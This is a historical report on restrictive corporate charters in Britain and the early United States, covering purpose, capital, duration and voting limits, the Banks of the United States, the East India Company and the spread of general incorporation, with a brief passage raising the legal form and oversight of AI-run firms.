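# Restrictive corporate charters, the move to general incorporation, and AI-run firms

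## What a corporate charter is

A corporate charter is the legal instrument that creates a corporation and states its powers and limits. A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a separate person, able to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Today founders in Britain or the United States can form one by filing papers and paying a fee. Until well into the nineteenth century, most had to ask a government for a charter. The charter usually named the business the corporation could carry on, often capped the property it could hold, and sometimes set the year it would end. Both countries later opened incorporation to anyone who registered, and most of these limits disappeared. They are relevant again because AI systems can now make many of a business's decisions, which raises the question of what legal form an AI-run firm should have and what restrictions it should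 face.

### Ten investors and a bridge

Suppose ten people in the 1780s want to build a toll bridge. It will take a year or two to build and decades to pay for itself, and its timber alone would be worth very little. The ten need a way to keep their money, and later the bridge, from being split up.

If they simply agree to share the profits, the law makes them a partnership. *Locking in Capital* (Blair, 2003), a study of why American businesses sought charters, describes partnership law in the early nineteenth century. Courts did not regard a partnership as a separate entity, so the ten would own the land and the structure between them. Any partner could sign a contract that bound the other nine, and each could lose everything he owned to the firm's debts. Any partner could also end the partnership at any time and force a sale of the assets. If they had agreed on a fixed term, he could probably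 still leave early, though he might owe damages. The death, insanity or bankruptcy of any partner dissolved the firm automatically. With ten partners over forty years, at least one of these events is close to certain.

Lawyers could draft around some of this. In an unincorporated joint-stock company, trustees held the assets and members held transferable shares, so an investor could sell out while the assets stayed with the trustees. But courts treated the arrangement as a kind of partnership, whatever its articles said. The promoters of a scheme to make Pennsylvania's Lehigh River navigable and bring coal down it tried this form from 1818. They reorganised repeatedly, and two of the three founders had to buy out the third. In 1822 the state legislature granted them a charter, partly because, in the words of the act, they had "great difficulty in procuring the necessary subscriptions" while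 unincorporated. A year later seven promoters of another coal company published a pamphlet asking for a charter. Their first worry was that a dead partner's share might pass to infant children or scattered relations, and work would stop while a court divided the property. They knew that trusts could help, but thought them too complicated for "plain men of business" to draft or understand.

| | Partnership | Unincorporated joint-stock company | Corporation |
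|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the bridge | The ten partners | Trustees, for the members | The corporation |
| An investor dies | The firm dissolves | His shares pass to his heirs, but a court may apply partnership law | His shares pass to his heirs and the business continues |
| An investor wants his money back | He can force a sale | He sells his shares, and may still be able to force a sale | He sells his shares |
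| An investor goes bankrupt | The firm dissolves | Uncertain | His creditors can take his shares but not the bridge |
| The bridge cannot pay its debts | Each partner owes them all | The members probably owe them | Usually only the corporation owes them |

### What incorporation adds

With a charter, the bridge belongs to the corporation, a legal person separate from the ten investors, who own its shares. Because it is separate, the corporation continues to exist as members come and go, which lawyers called perpetual succession. Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the standard eighteenth-century account of English law, called perpetual succession "the very end" of incorporation, meaning its purpose.

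A shareholder also could not take his capital out. Early charters let directors pay dividends from profits, and a shareholder had no right to a dividend until the directors declared one. Blair regards this lock-in as the critical advantage of the corporate form, because lenders, suppliers and skilled managers could commit to a business that no single investor could break up. The directors, however, could still pay capital out to shareholders. Massachusetts chartered the Boston Manufacturing Company in 1813 with a capital of $300,000. The company lost its most cautious founder in 1817, and in the 1820s its directors paid large dividends, including one of $90,000 from money that new shareholders had just put in.

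Incorporation also protected the bridge from the investors' private creditors. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call this protection "entity shielding" and argue that only law can supply it. To arrange it by contract, each of the ten investors would have to persuade everyone who ever lent him money to give up any claim on the bridge. His own loans would then cost more, while all ten would share the benefit of cheaper credit for the bridge. Each would therefore have a reason to skip the waivers, and the other nine would have no practical way to check. Partnership law provided a weak form of entity shielding by giving the firm's creditors first claim on its assets. Corporations had a stronger form, because a shareholder's creditors could not force them to liquidate.

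Limited liability, which works in the opposite direction, means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. A company can achieve much of this by contract, because its agents can write a waiver of claims against shareholders into its agreements. Hansmann and colleagues note that many English joint-stock companies did so before the law made limited liability the default. But a waiver does not bind someone who never signed it, such as a traveller who falls through a rotten plank.

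Scholars disagree about how much limited liability mattered. Hansmann and colleagues rank it well below entity shielding. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026), replies that New York's lawyers and judges of the time thought it essential. He cites an 1822 decision that listed it among the only advantages of incorporating under the state's manufacturing law. An episode from 1784, described in Davis's *Eighteenth Century Business Corporations in the United States* (1917), supports him. After the legislature denied the Bank of New York a charter, a subscriber refused to pay for his shares because he would be liable for the bank's debts "to the extent of his whole fortune". The coal promoters of 1823, however, put inheritance first and personal debts second. The order probably depended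 on the business, since a bank could lose far more than its owners had paid in, while a mine mainly needed to avoid being broken up.

Limited liability did not always come with a charter either. Davis found one eighteenth-century American corporation, the Hamilton Manufacturing Society of New York, whose 1797 charter excluded it. New York courts read the state's 1811 manufacturing act as making shareholders of a failed company liable for a further sum equal to the face value of their stock. In California, from 1849 to 1931, each shareholder owed a proportional part of the company's debts.

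### Who could grant a charter

English law treated incorporation as a privilege, not a right. Davis (1917) explains in *Corporations in the American Colonies* that the Crown normally granted it by a charter in the form of letters patent. Parliament could also create a corporation with the king's assent, but in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries it seldom did so directly. Its acts mostly confirmed royal charters or limited what the Crown could grant. In the colonies, the power to incorporate passed to proprietors, governors and assemblies, often by implication.

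After independence, the state legislatures took over the power to grant charters. When the governor of New Jersey issued a charter to a Baptist church on his own authority in 1778, the assembly unanimously declared it void. It was less clear whether Congress shared the power. Congress chartered the Bank of North America in 1781, although James Madison thought it had no authority to do so, and the bank got state charters too as a precaution. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 considered giving Congress an express power of incorporation but left it out. Congress chartered a national bank anyway, and in 1819 the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so. Federal charters remained rare, and most businesses could get a charter only from a state legislature.

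A corporation created by charter has only the powers granted by its charter and those the law gives every corporation. The powers common to all corporations were holding property, suing and being sued, using a common seal, making by-laws and appointing officers. Any other power, such as taking tolls or compelling landowners to sell, had to appear in the charter. A bridge-building corporation could not use its spare cash to open a brewery unless its charter allowed it, although its members could do so as individuals with their own money. An act beyond a corporation's powers is called *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

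Legislators also expected something in return for a charter. In an 1809 decision that Blair quotes, Virginia's highest court said that people whose object was "merely private or selfish" had "no adequate claim upon the legislature".

### From petition to passage

A special act is a statute that creates or alters one named corporation. According to Cox and Hazen's *The Evolution of Corporations in England and America*, a private bill had to go through committee, pass both houses and receive the governor's signature, and a corporation that later wanted new privileges or a change to its charter had to repeat the process. Davis adds that the promoters first petitioned for permission to introduce the bill and gave their reasons, and a committee might consider the petition and consult them freely. Some legislatures also required an advertisement in the places affected, which gave the towns a chance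 to object. Lobbying was common. The legislatures charged nothing and worked fairly quickly, whereas a royal charter had been slow and expensive.

The Charles River Bridge, between Boston and Charlestown, is the fastest example of this sequence. Thomas Russell petitioned the Massachusetts legislature, the General Court, early in 1785. Boston's town meeting voted in favour on 10 February. A rival group petitioned for a different site, and on 26 February a joint committee of the two houses chose Russell's. The act passed less than a fortnight later, investors had taken up all the shares by 29 March, and the bridge opened on 17 June 1786. In 1787 the Senate passed a bill for a bridge between Beverly and Salem, but the House rejected it by a majority of twenty, and the promoters' leader, the merchant George Cabot, had to win a rehearing before they got their charter.

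Charters often reflected the petitions that requested them. When the Massachusetts General Court chartered a bridge over the Sheepscot River in 1793, the preamble to *An Act for Incorporating Certain Persons* recited the petitioners' request almost as they would have made it, including the "reasonable" toll. According to Davis, legislatures seem to have granted the earliest charters substantially as the applicants had drafted them. Some of the limits in a charter may therefore have been the promoters' own description of their project rather than restraints imposed by lawmakers.

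An association that already existed became a corporation as soon as the governor signed the act. If the promoters still had to find investors, the corporation began when the subscribers organised under the act. Pennsylvania and New Jersey added a step for road, bridge and canal companies, in which the governor issued the formal charter on terms set by the legislature.

### The limits

Three kinds of charter limit matter most in this report. A purpose clause lists the business the corporation may carry on. A capital cap limits the stock or property it may hold. A duration limit ends the corporation after a fixed term unless the legislature renews its charter.

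Limits on purpose and duration both appear in the title of the 1785 act reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837). The act incorporated certain persons "for the purpose of building a bridge" and "supporting the same, during forty years", after which the bridge was to become the property of the state. When the legislature authorised a competing bridge in 1792, it lengthened the first bridge's term to seventy years. New York's 1811 manufacturing act is an early example of a capital cap, limiting each company to $100,000. A duration limit does not contradict perpetual succession, because the corporation still survives the deaths of its members until its term ends.

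All three worked by sending the owners back to the legislature. If the ten investors wanted to run a ferry as well, raise money for a second bridge or keep taking tolls after the term expired, they needed a new act, and the lawmakers could refuse or ask for something in exchange. The arrangement depended on somebody noticing when a corporation went ahead without asking. The state's main remedy in that case was *quo warranto*, a lawsuit in which it demands proof of a corporation's right to act and can seek forfeiture of the charter. A legislature could also keep a reserved power, a clause or statute that lets it amend or repeal a charter. Davis traces the first such clause in an American business charter to a Connecticut silk company in 1789.

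### General incorporation and firms from elsewhere

Under general incorporation, a standing law lets any group that meets set conditions form a corporation by registering. Massachusetts passed such a law for water companies in 1799. New York's act of 1811 covered any five or more people who wanted to make textiles, glass, metal goods or certain paints. Before a state had a general law, a business could incorporate only if the legislature passed a special law for it (Hilt 2017, *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*). But general incorporation did not by itself mean fewer limits. Hilt points out that some general statutes were highly restrictive, while some states without one granted special charters freely. Under the New York act, founders no longer had to petition the legislature, but their purposes were still restricted to a list and their capital was still capped. The rules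 on how founders obtained a charter and on what it allowed them to do changed at different times.

A corporation that does business in a state or country under a charter from somewhere else is called a foreign corporation there, so a Delaware company is foreign in New York. If a state admits foreign corporations on easy terms, founders can avoid its limits by incorporating in another state. This leads to charter competition, in which states or countries offer more attractive company law to win incorporations and the fees they bring. One attraction was permission to form a holding company, a corporation whose business is to own shares of other corporations. A group of companies owned by one holding company can together carry on activities that each company's charter forbids it to carry on alone.

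### AI-run firms

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the ordinary decisions, with or without human owners. If the ten investors keep their shares but let an AI system manage the tolls, repairs and borrowing, the firm still has human owners. They can elect directors, replace the system, collect the profits or wind the company up, and a regulator has people to question. In a firm with no human owners, nobody holds the shares or no shares exist, and the profits stay in the business or go where its founding documents specify. Nobody in such a firm has both a financial reason to watch the system and the legal power to stop it, unless the law gives someone both.

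Property without owners is not new. Hansmann and colleagues point to nonprofit corporations and charitable trusts, whose assets back only commitments made in the organisation's own name. Those bodies still have human managers or trustees, so a firm with neither human owners nor human managers would be new. The statutes and bills of 2025 and 2026 bear on whether any existing law allows such a firm.

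### From 1720 to 2026

In 1720 Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which appeared to outlaw the sale of shares in unchartered companies. It repealed the act in 1825. After independence, American states began to charter many business corporations. New York opened incorporation to some manufacturers in 1811, and Connecticut opened it to any lawful business in 1837. Britain began to let companies incorporate by registering in 1844. Many other American states had general incorporation laws by the end of the 1850s. Late in the nineteenth century New Jersey, and then Delaware, attracted companies from other states by offering looser terms. In 2026 Montana held a vote on the powers it gives its corporations, while lawmakers elsewhere considered the legal standing of AI systems. Did the limits in charters constrain firms over those three centuries, and what did that depend on?

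## What the charters said

Early American charters varied far more than the popular picture suggests, in which legislatures held every corporation to a narrow purpose, a small capital and a short life. In *Rise of the Corporation Nation*, Wright (2010) counted 319 American business corporations chartered before 1801. Turnpikes, bridges and canals made up 209 of them and banks 29, while only seven were manufacturers. Davis compared the clauses of nearly the same set of charters. Both sets are small compared with later chartering. Wright, in *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics*, puts the number of corporations chartered by special act between 1790 and 1860 at over 22,000. The eighteenth-century charters therefore show which clauses legislatures began with, but they are a weak guide to how common each clause was by 1840.

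### Purpose, capital and land

Most purpose clauses were loose, but legislatures often added a ban on some other line of business. Most banks and insurance companies could not trade in goods, which Davis takes as a sign of how much people feared trading corporations. Some insurers had much tighter limits. Maryland forbade the Baltimore Equitable Society, chartered in 1794, to insure a house for more than £5,500 or to insure one more than five miles outside the city.

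Other purpose clauses were broad. In 1791 Maryland allowed a fire insurance company to build a gunpowder magazine and to license chimney sweeps. New York chartered the Manhattan Company in 1799 to supply water, but a clause in the act let it use its surplus capital in financial business. The company opened a bank almost at once and did little to supply water.

Capital caps differed from state to state. Virginia's 1795 act for the Fairfax and Loudoun turnpike capped capital at $245,000, while New York authorised its largest turnpike company to raise only $80,000. Massachusetts set no cap in its turnpike charters, because nobody could be sure what a road would cost, and let each company decide how many shares to issue. Some caps were too high to matter. Congress required $400,000 in subscriptions before it would incorporate the Bank of North America in 1781, but the directors could then raise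 the capital to $10 million whenever they liked, as Baldwin noted in a 1902 survey of the earliest American business corporations.

Most charters also limited landholding, either to a stated value or to what the business needed, and a few set the limit at a multiple of the company's capital. The limit in New Jersey's 1791 charter for a large manufacturing society was so generous that, in Davis's view, the society could have become a land company.

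### Duration, tolls and dividends

Bank charters with a time limit usually ran for twenty years, though several in Massachusetts ran for ten. But 13 of the 29 banks on Davis's list had no time limit in their original charters, including every bank in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The Bank of North America's charter had no limit either. Pennsylvania repealed the bank's state charter in 1785, and supporters of the repeal argued that the assembly had never meant to create something permanent. Thomas Paine, who wrote in the bank's defence, conceded that the missing time limit invited abuse and that a later generation could set the charter aside. In 1787 the bank accepted a more restrictive fourteen-year charter.

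Legislatures handled toll companies differently. Perhaps the most common arrangement was a perpetual charter that capped dividends, at 12% a year for Massachusetts turnpikes and 14% for New York ones. Massachusetts often gave bridge companies perpetual charters but allowed their tolls to be revised after a few decades. New Hampshire could buy out a turnpike after a period such as forty years by repaying what the owners had spent plus 12% a year, less the profits they had already taken.

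In Connecticut, a turnpike passed to the public once its tolls had repaid the owners' investment plus a return, typically 12% a year. If a road cost $10,000, the owners were due $1,200 a year before any tolls went towards repaying the original sum. Depending on its traffic, a road could become free within a generation or never. In 1798, Pennsylvania instead required the Germantown and Reading turnpike company to use profits above 9% to buy back its shares at face value. The road would become free when no shares were left.

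These ceilings look less strict when compared with what investors could earn elsewhere. Banks, the most successful corporations of the period, typically paid 8% to 10%, so a turnpike with a 12% ceiling could pay more than a bank before reaching its limit. Many charters also protected owners from low returns by letting the company raise its tolls, or apply to raise them, if they brought in less than a stated percentage of the money spent, usually 6%. Legislatures were sympathetic when costs overran. The Andover Bridge in Massachusetts obtained changes of this kind in 1796 and 1799.

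Parliament also used price clauses, and American drafters borrowed from English models for some canal and bridge charters. The 1766 act for the Trent and Mersey Canal capped the toll at one and a half pence per ton per mile. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway's act of 1826 required the company to lower its rates if its dividend passed 10%. Parliament generally set no expiry date for canal and railway companies, so the toll schedule was the main continuing limit on their earnings.

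### Debts and personal liability

Debt ceilings appeared mostly in bank charters. Massachusetts's first bank charter, in 1784, was very loose, but the state later limited a bank's debts to twice its capital plus whatever it held in deposits. Directors were personally liable for any excess. This made the people who could most easily prevent a breach pay for it, and it gave unpaid creditors a reason to look for one.

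Few charters made ordinary shareholders liable for a company's debts. Virginia's 1792 charter for the Bank of Alexandria did, but only if the bank's debts exceeded four times its capital, and creditors had to pursue the directors first. An older example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Pennsylvania incorporated in 1768. Its members paid a deposit for seven years of cover. According to Baldwin, a member could lose that deposit and half as much again if claims were heavy enough. Since the members were insuring one another, this was closer to an extra premium than to a penalty on investors.

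### Voting limits

Most charters limited the votes of large shareholders. A ceiling of ten votes per person was common, and almost every turnpike had some ceiling. The usual rule for Massachusetts banks was one vote for the first $100 of stock and one for each further $200, up to ten, so a shareholder reached the maximum at $1,900. In 1792 Connecticut went further and capped the number of shares one person could hold in its Hartford and New Haven banks, although it dropped the Hartford limit four years later.

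Alexander Hamilton, who designed the Bank of the United States, thought one vote per share made it too easy for a few large holders "to monopolize the power and benefits of the bank". He also rejected one vote per person, because it gave large investors too little weight. One vote per person was the rule at the Bank of England, whose charter was otherwise his model, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The First Bank of the United States*.

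Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler argue in *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* (2014) that many early corporations were local monopolies whose shareholders were also their customers. Merchants bought shares in the bank they borrowed from, and landowners bought shares in the turnpike that ran past their farms. An investor who gained control could charge the others high prices or favour his own business. Voting limits made this harder, protecting the other shareholders more as customers than as investors. On this account, the limits faded when companies sold mainly to people who did not own their shares.

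The early charters fit this explanation fairly well. Nearly all turnpikes had voting limits, while New Jersey's manufacturing society, whose customers could buy elsewhere, had one vote per share. *Of Bodies Politic and Pecuniary* (Guenther 2019), a history of corporate purpose, finds that shareholders in many early companies did not expect their shares to earn a return, which makes sense if they mainly wanted the road. The argument is especially persuasive for banks. The law capped interest rates, and Wright observes that banks therefore could not meet the demand for loans. Whoever controlled the board could decide which merchants got credit.

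Two cases fit less well. Massachusetts usually left voting rules out of its bridge charters, even though a bridge is close to a local monopoly. Perhaps the fixed tolls already protected the people who crossed. The Free Society of Traders, a Pennsylvania trading and land company of 1682, allowed nobody more than three votes, although many of its subscribers were investors in England who would never buy from it. Subscribers had to live in Pennsylvania or own a good deal of settled land there to get more than one vote, so the rule may have been meant more to keep control in the colony.

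### Privileges and loose charters

Many of these companies also received valuable privileges. Road, bridge and canal companies almost always got the power to take private land for their works, with compensation. New York paid $92,000 for shares in one struggling canal company. Wright finds that few charters promised an explicit monopoly, fewer than critics claimed. New Jersey gave one company the sole right to sell maps of the state for fifteen years, because a rival could otherwise have copied the first map without paying for a survey. Some bridge companies had a guarantee that no competitor would build within a certain distance. Where a company did have a monopoly, the state regularly capped its tolls, interest or dividends in return.

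Some charters had hardly any limits. The Massachusetts Bank's charter of 1784 did not limit the bank's duration or fix its capital. It did little more than bar the bank from using its funds in trade, cap its property and allow the legislature to have its books examined. The state's later bank charters were much stricter, and the legislature eventually altered the 1784 charter over the bank's protest. Pennsylvania's charters were generally long and detailed, while Massachusetts left its road and bridge companies much freedom. Davis attributes much of the variety to amateur drafting, in which legislators copied old acts and individual members inserted favourite clauses.

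### Whether companies complied

We cannot tell from a charter's text whether anyone obeyed it. To enforce the dividend ceilings, a legislature had to know whether a turnpike's profits had passed 12%, so many charters required toll companies to report their receipts and expenses every few years. But Davis found no penalty for failing to report, and he concluded that the requirement was commonly "a dead letter". The Bank of Alexandria reported regularly, but many banks and insurers seem to have ignored similar clauses.

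Other limits had similar problems. When legislatures restricted how many shares one person could subscribe for, speculators applied under several names, some of them invented. In 1793 a director of a New York canal company resigned because two of his colleagues owned no shares, contrary to the charter. Connecticut made a few turnpike companies post bonds of $10,000 to $50,000 to guarantee they would finish their roads on time, but Davis found no evidence that any company forfeited its bond. Legislatures freely extended construction deadlines.

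A charter's expiry date takes effect even if nobody has been watching the company. Congress put one in the charters of both the First and Second Banks of the United States, and both charters expired.

### The first Bank of the United States

The U.S. Congress chartered the Bank on 25 February 1791, after a House vote of 39 to 20 (Econlib, *Bank Controversies*). It chartered a second Bank with the same name in 1816 (text: Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *Charter der Second Bank of the United States, 1816*). The 1816 act copied much of the 1791 act, but with larger figures and more federal control.

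| | First Bank (1791) | Second Bank (1816) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 million | $35 million |
| Ceiling on all property, including capital | $15 million | $55 million |
| End of term | 4 March 1811 | 3 March 1836 |
| Ceiling on debts, beyond deposits | $10 million | $35 million |
| Highest interest rate on loans | 6% | 6% |
| Most it could lend the federal government without a special law | $100,000 | $500,000 |
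| Most votes for one shareholder | 30 | 30 |
| Directors | 25, elected by shareholders | 20 elected, 5 appointed by the President |
| Payment to the government for the charter | None | $1.5 million |

The 1791 charter limited the Bank mostly to banking. It could hold the land it needed for its offices and land it had taken as security or in payment of a debt. It could deal in bills of exchange (written orders to pay money), gold and silver, and goods that a borrower had pledged and failed to redeem. Anyone who ordered or took part in other trading forfeited three times the value of the goods, and half of that went to whoever reported the trade. Most state charters offered no comparable reward.

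Directors were personally liable for any debt above the ceiling, and a creditor could sue them or their heirs. A director who had been absent or had voted against the borrowing could avoid liability only by promptly notifying the President of the United States and a meeting of the shareholders, so dissenting directors had a reason to report the others.

Subscribers paid three quarters of the price of their shares in government debt, which the Bank could sell, though it could not buy more. The Bank's lending to the government was limited, but Congress could authorise a larger loan at any time. By the end of 1795 the government owed the Bank over $6 million, or 60% of its capital, according to Cowen's *The First Bank of the United States*. The directors became alarmed and demanded repayment, and the Treasury sold its shares in the Bank to raise the money.

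A shareholder's votes rose more slowly than their shares. Two shares carried one vote, thirty carried ten, and 200 carried the maximum of thirty. A hundred people with two shares each would together have a hundred votes for the same 200 shares. The Bank also had to replace at least a quarter of its directors each year, apart from the president. The Treasury could demand statements of the Bank's deposits, notes and cash as often as once a week, but it could not inspect private customers' accounts.

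In return, the U.S. Congress promised to establish no other bank during the Bank's term. The promise did not bind the states, which kept chartering banks. Wright reports that the Bank steadily lost market share because its capital stayed fixed while state banks multiplied. This is some of the best evidence that a capital cap could hold a large company back. However, Cowen notes that the directors preferred stability to risk, so they might not have expanded quickly even without the cap.

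### The refusal of 1811

Congress began to consider renewal in March 1808, three years before the charter ended. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury Secretary, recommended it a year later. A House committee agreed in February 1810, but the bill stalled on the floor, and the shareholders tried again in December. On 24 January 1811 the House rejected renewal by 65 votes to 64. The Senate divided 17 to 17 on 20 February. Vice-President George Clinton, an enemy of both Gallatin and President Madison, broke the tie against the Bank, which closed on 3 March.

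Opponents said that the Bank was unconstitutional, that it concealed its profits, and that foreigners controlled it because they owned three quarters of the stock. Cowen rejects the last charge because foreigners could not elect directors. The charter prevented this indirectly, by allowing only shareholders living in the United States to vote by proxy. An investor in London would have had to cross the Atlantic to vote. State banks also lobbied against renewal. According to the ABA Banking Journal, they resented the Bank's power to discipline them by refusing to accept their notes.

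None of this required proof that the Bank had broken its charter. Cowen, who thinks the Bank did its work very well, concludes that the refusal "had precious little to do with banking". The duration limit ended what was then the country's largest enterprise on time and without a lawsuit. The limit was also crude, because a well-run bank would have faced the same vote as a badly run one.

### The second Bank and Pennsylvania

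Several clauses in the 1816 charter addressed complaints made in 1811. Only American citizens could vote for directors. Committees of Congress could inspect the Bank's books, and either Congress or the President could start a lawsuit to have the charter forfeited. If the Bank refused to pay its notes or deposits in gold or silver on demand, it owed the holder 12% annual interest until it paid.

The Bank's supporters passed a renewal bill in 1832, four years before its charter expired, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed it. Voteview's *22nd Congress > Senate > Vote 277* records a Senate vote of 22 to 19 on 13 July to override the veto, well short of the necessary two thirds. The 1816 act required the government to keep its money in the Bank unless the Treasury Secretary ordered otherwise and gave Congress his reasons. In 1833, with the charter still in force, the Treasury used that exception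 to stop depositing federal money there.

The federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States lapsed in March 1836. Its terms let the Bank use its corporate name for two more years, but only to settle its affairs and sell its property. The Bank did not need to close, because Pennsylvania had granted it a state charter a few weeks earlier in exchange for large payments to the state and support for public works. It lost the privileges that Congress controlled, including its special position with the federal government, but kept its shareholders, its headquarters and a capital of $35 million. The expiry date could not end the business while another legislature was willing to charter it. The Bank failed in 1841 after heavy losses, some of them from speculation in cotton.

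### The East India Company

Parliament had more leverage over the East India Company, which had no rival legislature to turn to. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 for fifteen years and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By the late eighteenth century it also governed large parts of India, and Parliament was renewing its privileges for about twenty years at a time. Each renewal gave Parliament a chance to change the terms and gave merchants outside the company a deadline to organise by.

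The 1793 renewal of the East India Company's charter left its monopoly in place but required it to set aside some space on its ships for private merchants' goods. In 1813, after a campaign by merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow, Parliament opened the trade with India to other British firms. The company kept its monopoly on tea and on trade with China until 1833, when Parliament ended that too and required the company to wind up its commercial business. The company continued to govern India on the Crown's behalf.

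This gradual approach avoided the choice that Congress faced in 1811 between renewing a corporation and closing it. But it took forty years to get from the first concession to private traders to the end of the monopoly, and Indian taxpayers had to fund the dividend of 10.5% a year that the 1833 act guaranteed to shareholders. Parliament renewed the company's powers once more in 1853, this time without a fixed term. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, it transferred the government of India to the Crown. The company ceased to exist in 1874.

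## Charter counts and state comparisons

Historians have counted early US corporations far more thoroughly than they have measured the effects of charter limits on them. Sylla and Wright (2013) give the fullest count in *Corporation formation in the antebellum United States in comparative context*. They found that state governments chartered 22,419 businesses by special act between 1790 and 1860, with authorised capital of at least $4.58 billion. The University of Pennsylvania hosts a public version of the data, *US Corporate Development 1790-1860* (2015). The total excludes companies formed under general laws. Wright puts these at "some thousands more" before 1860, but some states kept no record of them.

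### What authorised capital measures

Authorised capital is the amount a charter allowed or required a company to raise. Many charters gave a range. Sylla and Wright (2024), in *Scale and Scope in Early American Business History*, list the 500 largest American corporations of 1812 by authorised capital. Pennsylvania let the Bank of Pennsylvania have anything from $400,000 to $3 million. The bank ranks fourth in the country by the upper figure but would fall outside the top fifty by the lower one. The largest corporation on the list is the first Bank of the United States, which was already closing down.

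The gap between authorised and raised capital was widest for railroads. Their charters authorised at least $2.4 billion by 1860, over half of the national total, but the economic historian Albert Fishlow estimated that investors had put only about $1.1 billion into American railroads by then. Many of the companies were new and had hardly begun to raise funds, and others never did much. Turnpike companies got charters easily, but up to half of them failed to finish their roads. Bank charters were much harder to get, and almost all the banks that received them opened. The number of working companies was therefore lower than the 22,419 charters counted.

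### The comparison with Europe

Sylla and Wright conclude that the United States had more corporations and more authorised capital than Britain, France or Prussia, in total and per person. By 1812 American legislatures had already granted over a thousand charters, while France had granted 13 and Prussia eight. The United Kingdom probably had no more than 200 to 300 joint-stock companies. Sylla and Wright attribute the differences between countries mainly to law and politics, and those among American states mainly to when and how each state's economy developed.

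Hannah (2013), in *The Corporate Economies of America and Europe 1790-1860*, accepts the American count but objects to the comparison. Counts of corporations leave out two business forms that gave European investors much of what a charter offered without asking a legislature. In France and Prussia, investors often used the commandite, a partnership in which the managers were liable for all the firm's debts and the silent investors could lose only what they had put in. Some commandites issued shares that traded on stock exchanges. In Britain, hundreds of businesses formed under a deed of settlement, which placed the assets with trustees.

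The omission is large. Hannah uses a database of British companies formed between 1720 and 1844, which includes 290 that Parliament authorised and 224 with deeds of settlement. The second group had more than twice as much nominal capital in total. But Hannah warns that this probably overstates the group's importance, because many of its companies were banks and insurers whose shareholders had paid only part of the nominal sum, and the American figures have the same weakness.

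When Hannah compares the capital that shareholders had paid in by 1860, the countries look much more alike. Britain had more corporate capital than the United States relative to the size of its economy, and stayed ahead until the twentieth century. The United States had more corporations, but they were smaller and more likely to disappear. American legislatures had opened the corporate form to more kinds of business, and to smaller ones, but this did not necessarily bring the country more corporate investment.

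Charter counts are an even poorer guide to access in Norway, which had no company statute until 1910. Founders wrote contracts, and the courts respected them. By that year Norway had 2,117 corporations per million people, compared with 2,913 in the United States and 1,241 in Britain. Hannah attributes the high numbers in Norway and the United States to how cheap and easy it was to form a company there. By the 1830s and 1840s, American legislatures granted special charters so readily that their system was hard to distinguish from free incorporation.

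### When the general laws arrived

Hilt searched every American state's annual laws and legal codes up to 1860 to find out when general statutes let founders of manufacturing firms incorporate by registering. These statutes are easy to miss because legislators called the resulting bodies "companies", "associations" or "private associations and partnerships". Hilt found eight acts missing from the standard list, which Susan Pace Hamill published in 1999.

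With the additions, Hilt's chronology shows several states adopting general incorporation and then giving it up, whereas the older list shows it spreading steadily after a slow start. Ohio copied New York's 1811 act in 1812, New Jersey in 1816 and Illinois in 1824, but all three later repealed their versions. By 1833 New York was again the only state with a general law for manufacturers. Pennsylvania passed one for certain ironmakers in 1836, and Connecticut and Michigan followed with broader laws in 1837. Nearly a decade then passed before Ohio and New Jersey tried again in 1846. Fifteen more states and territories passed general laws in the 1850s, and by 1860 Hilt counts 27 of 32 with a law in force. The share of Americans living under one rose from about 30% in the mid-1840s to over 90%.

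It is unclear why the early acts failed, and little evidence survives of how many founders used them. The chronology also covers only manufacturing. According to Hannah, manufacturers received about 15% of the special charters in Sylla and Wright's data. Banks and railroads had their own laws. Connecticut, for example, passed a general banking act in 1852 and stopped new banks from using it after 1855.

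Special charters remained common long after states passed general incorporation laws. Evans (1948), in *The Period of the Special Charter*, collected incorporation records from eight states and found that most American incorporations before about 1875 came through special charters. Some founders wanted terms that the general law did not allow, and others wanted the prestige. Connecticut's Willimantic Linen company asked for a special charter in 1853, sixteen years after the state passed its general law, because it hoped to raise money in Europe and thought the charter would improve its credit there.

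### New York's template

New York's 1811 act shows that a general law could change little. Besides listing the eligible industries and capping capital at $100,000, it limited each company to twenty years and nine directors, all of whom had to be shareholders and state residents. Shareholders had one vote per share and, as the courts read the act, double liability if the company failed.

Hilt notes that these terms closely resembled those in the special charters New York had recently given to manufacturers. The legislature had granted 25 such charters in 1809 and 1810, after only three before 1809. Embargoes and the approach of war had cut off British goods, and demand for charters was rising fast. The 1811 act moved routine cases to a filing office and kept the standard terms.

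Larger companies still got their charters from the legislature. In 1812 New York chartered the Clason Woollen Manufacturing Society with $500,000 of authorised capital, and the New York Manufacturing Company with $1.2 million, twelve times the ceiling in the general law.

Mississippi's 1857 law was far looser about how a company was run. It did not mention directors or a president, so founders could choose whether to have a board and could divide the votes as they liked. But incorporation was less certain than in New York, where a certificate that met the terms took effect on filing. Mississippi's governor could demand changes to a company's certificate or "withhold his approval entirely".

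Other Southern and border states restricted who could use their incorporation laws. Georgia's act applied to "free white citizens of the State", and Maryland's barred free Black people from forming corporations. Hilt suggests that Southern legislators may have worried less about what companies did because they controlled who could own them. This is speculation, but he does find that the South's looser rules on internal governance were not just a result of its late start or its small number of earlier charters.

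States with similar politics could also pass opposite laws. Jacksonian Democrats, who campaigned against corporate privilege, controlled the legislatures of both Iowa and Wisconsin when those states passed their first general acts. Iowa's 1847 law let even one person incorporate, set no maximum capital and left management entirely to the founders, though it limited companies to twenty years. Wisconsin's 1849 law made shareholders liable for all of a company's debts and gave each shareholder one vote regardless of investment, but the state dropped both rules in 1858. Iowa's lawmakers probably hoped to destroy corporate privilege by giving it to everyone, while Wisconsin's tried to make it less valuable.

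### What the laws still limited in 1860

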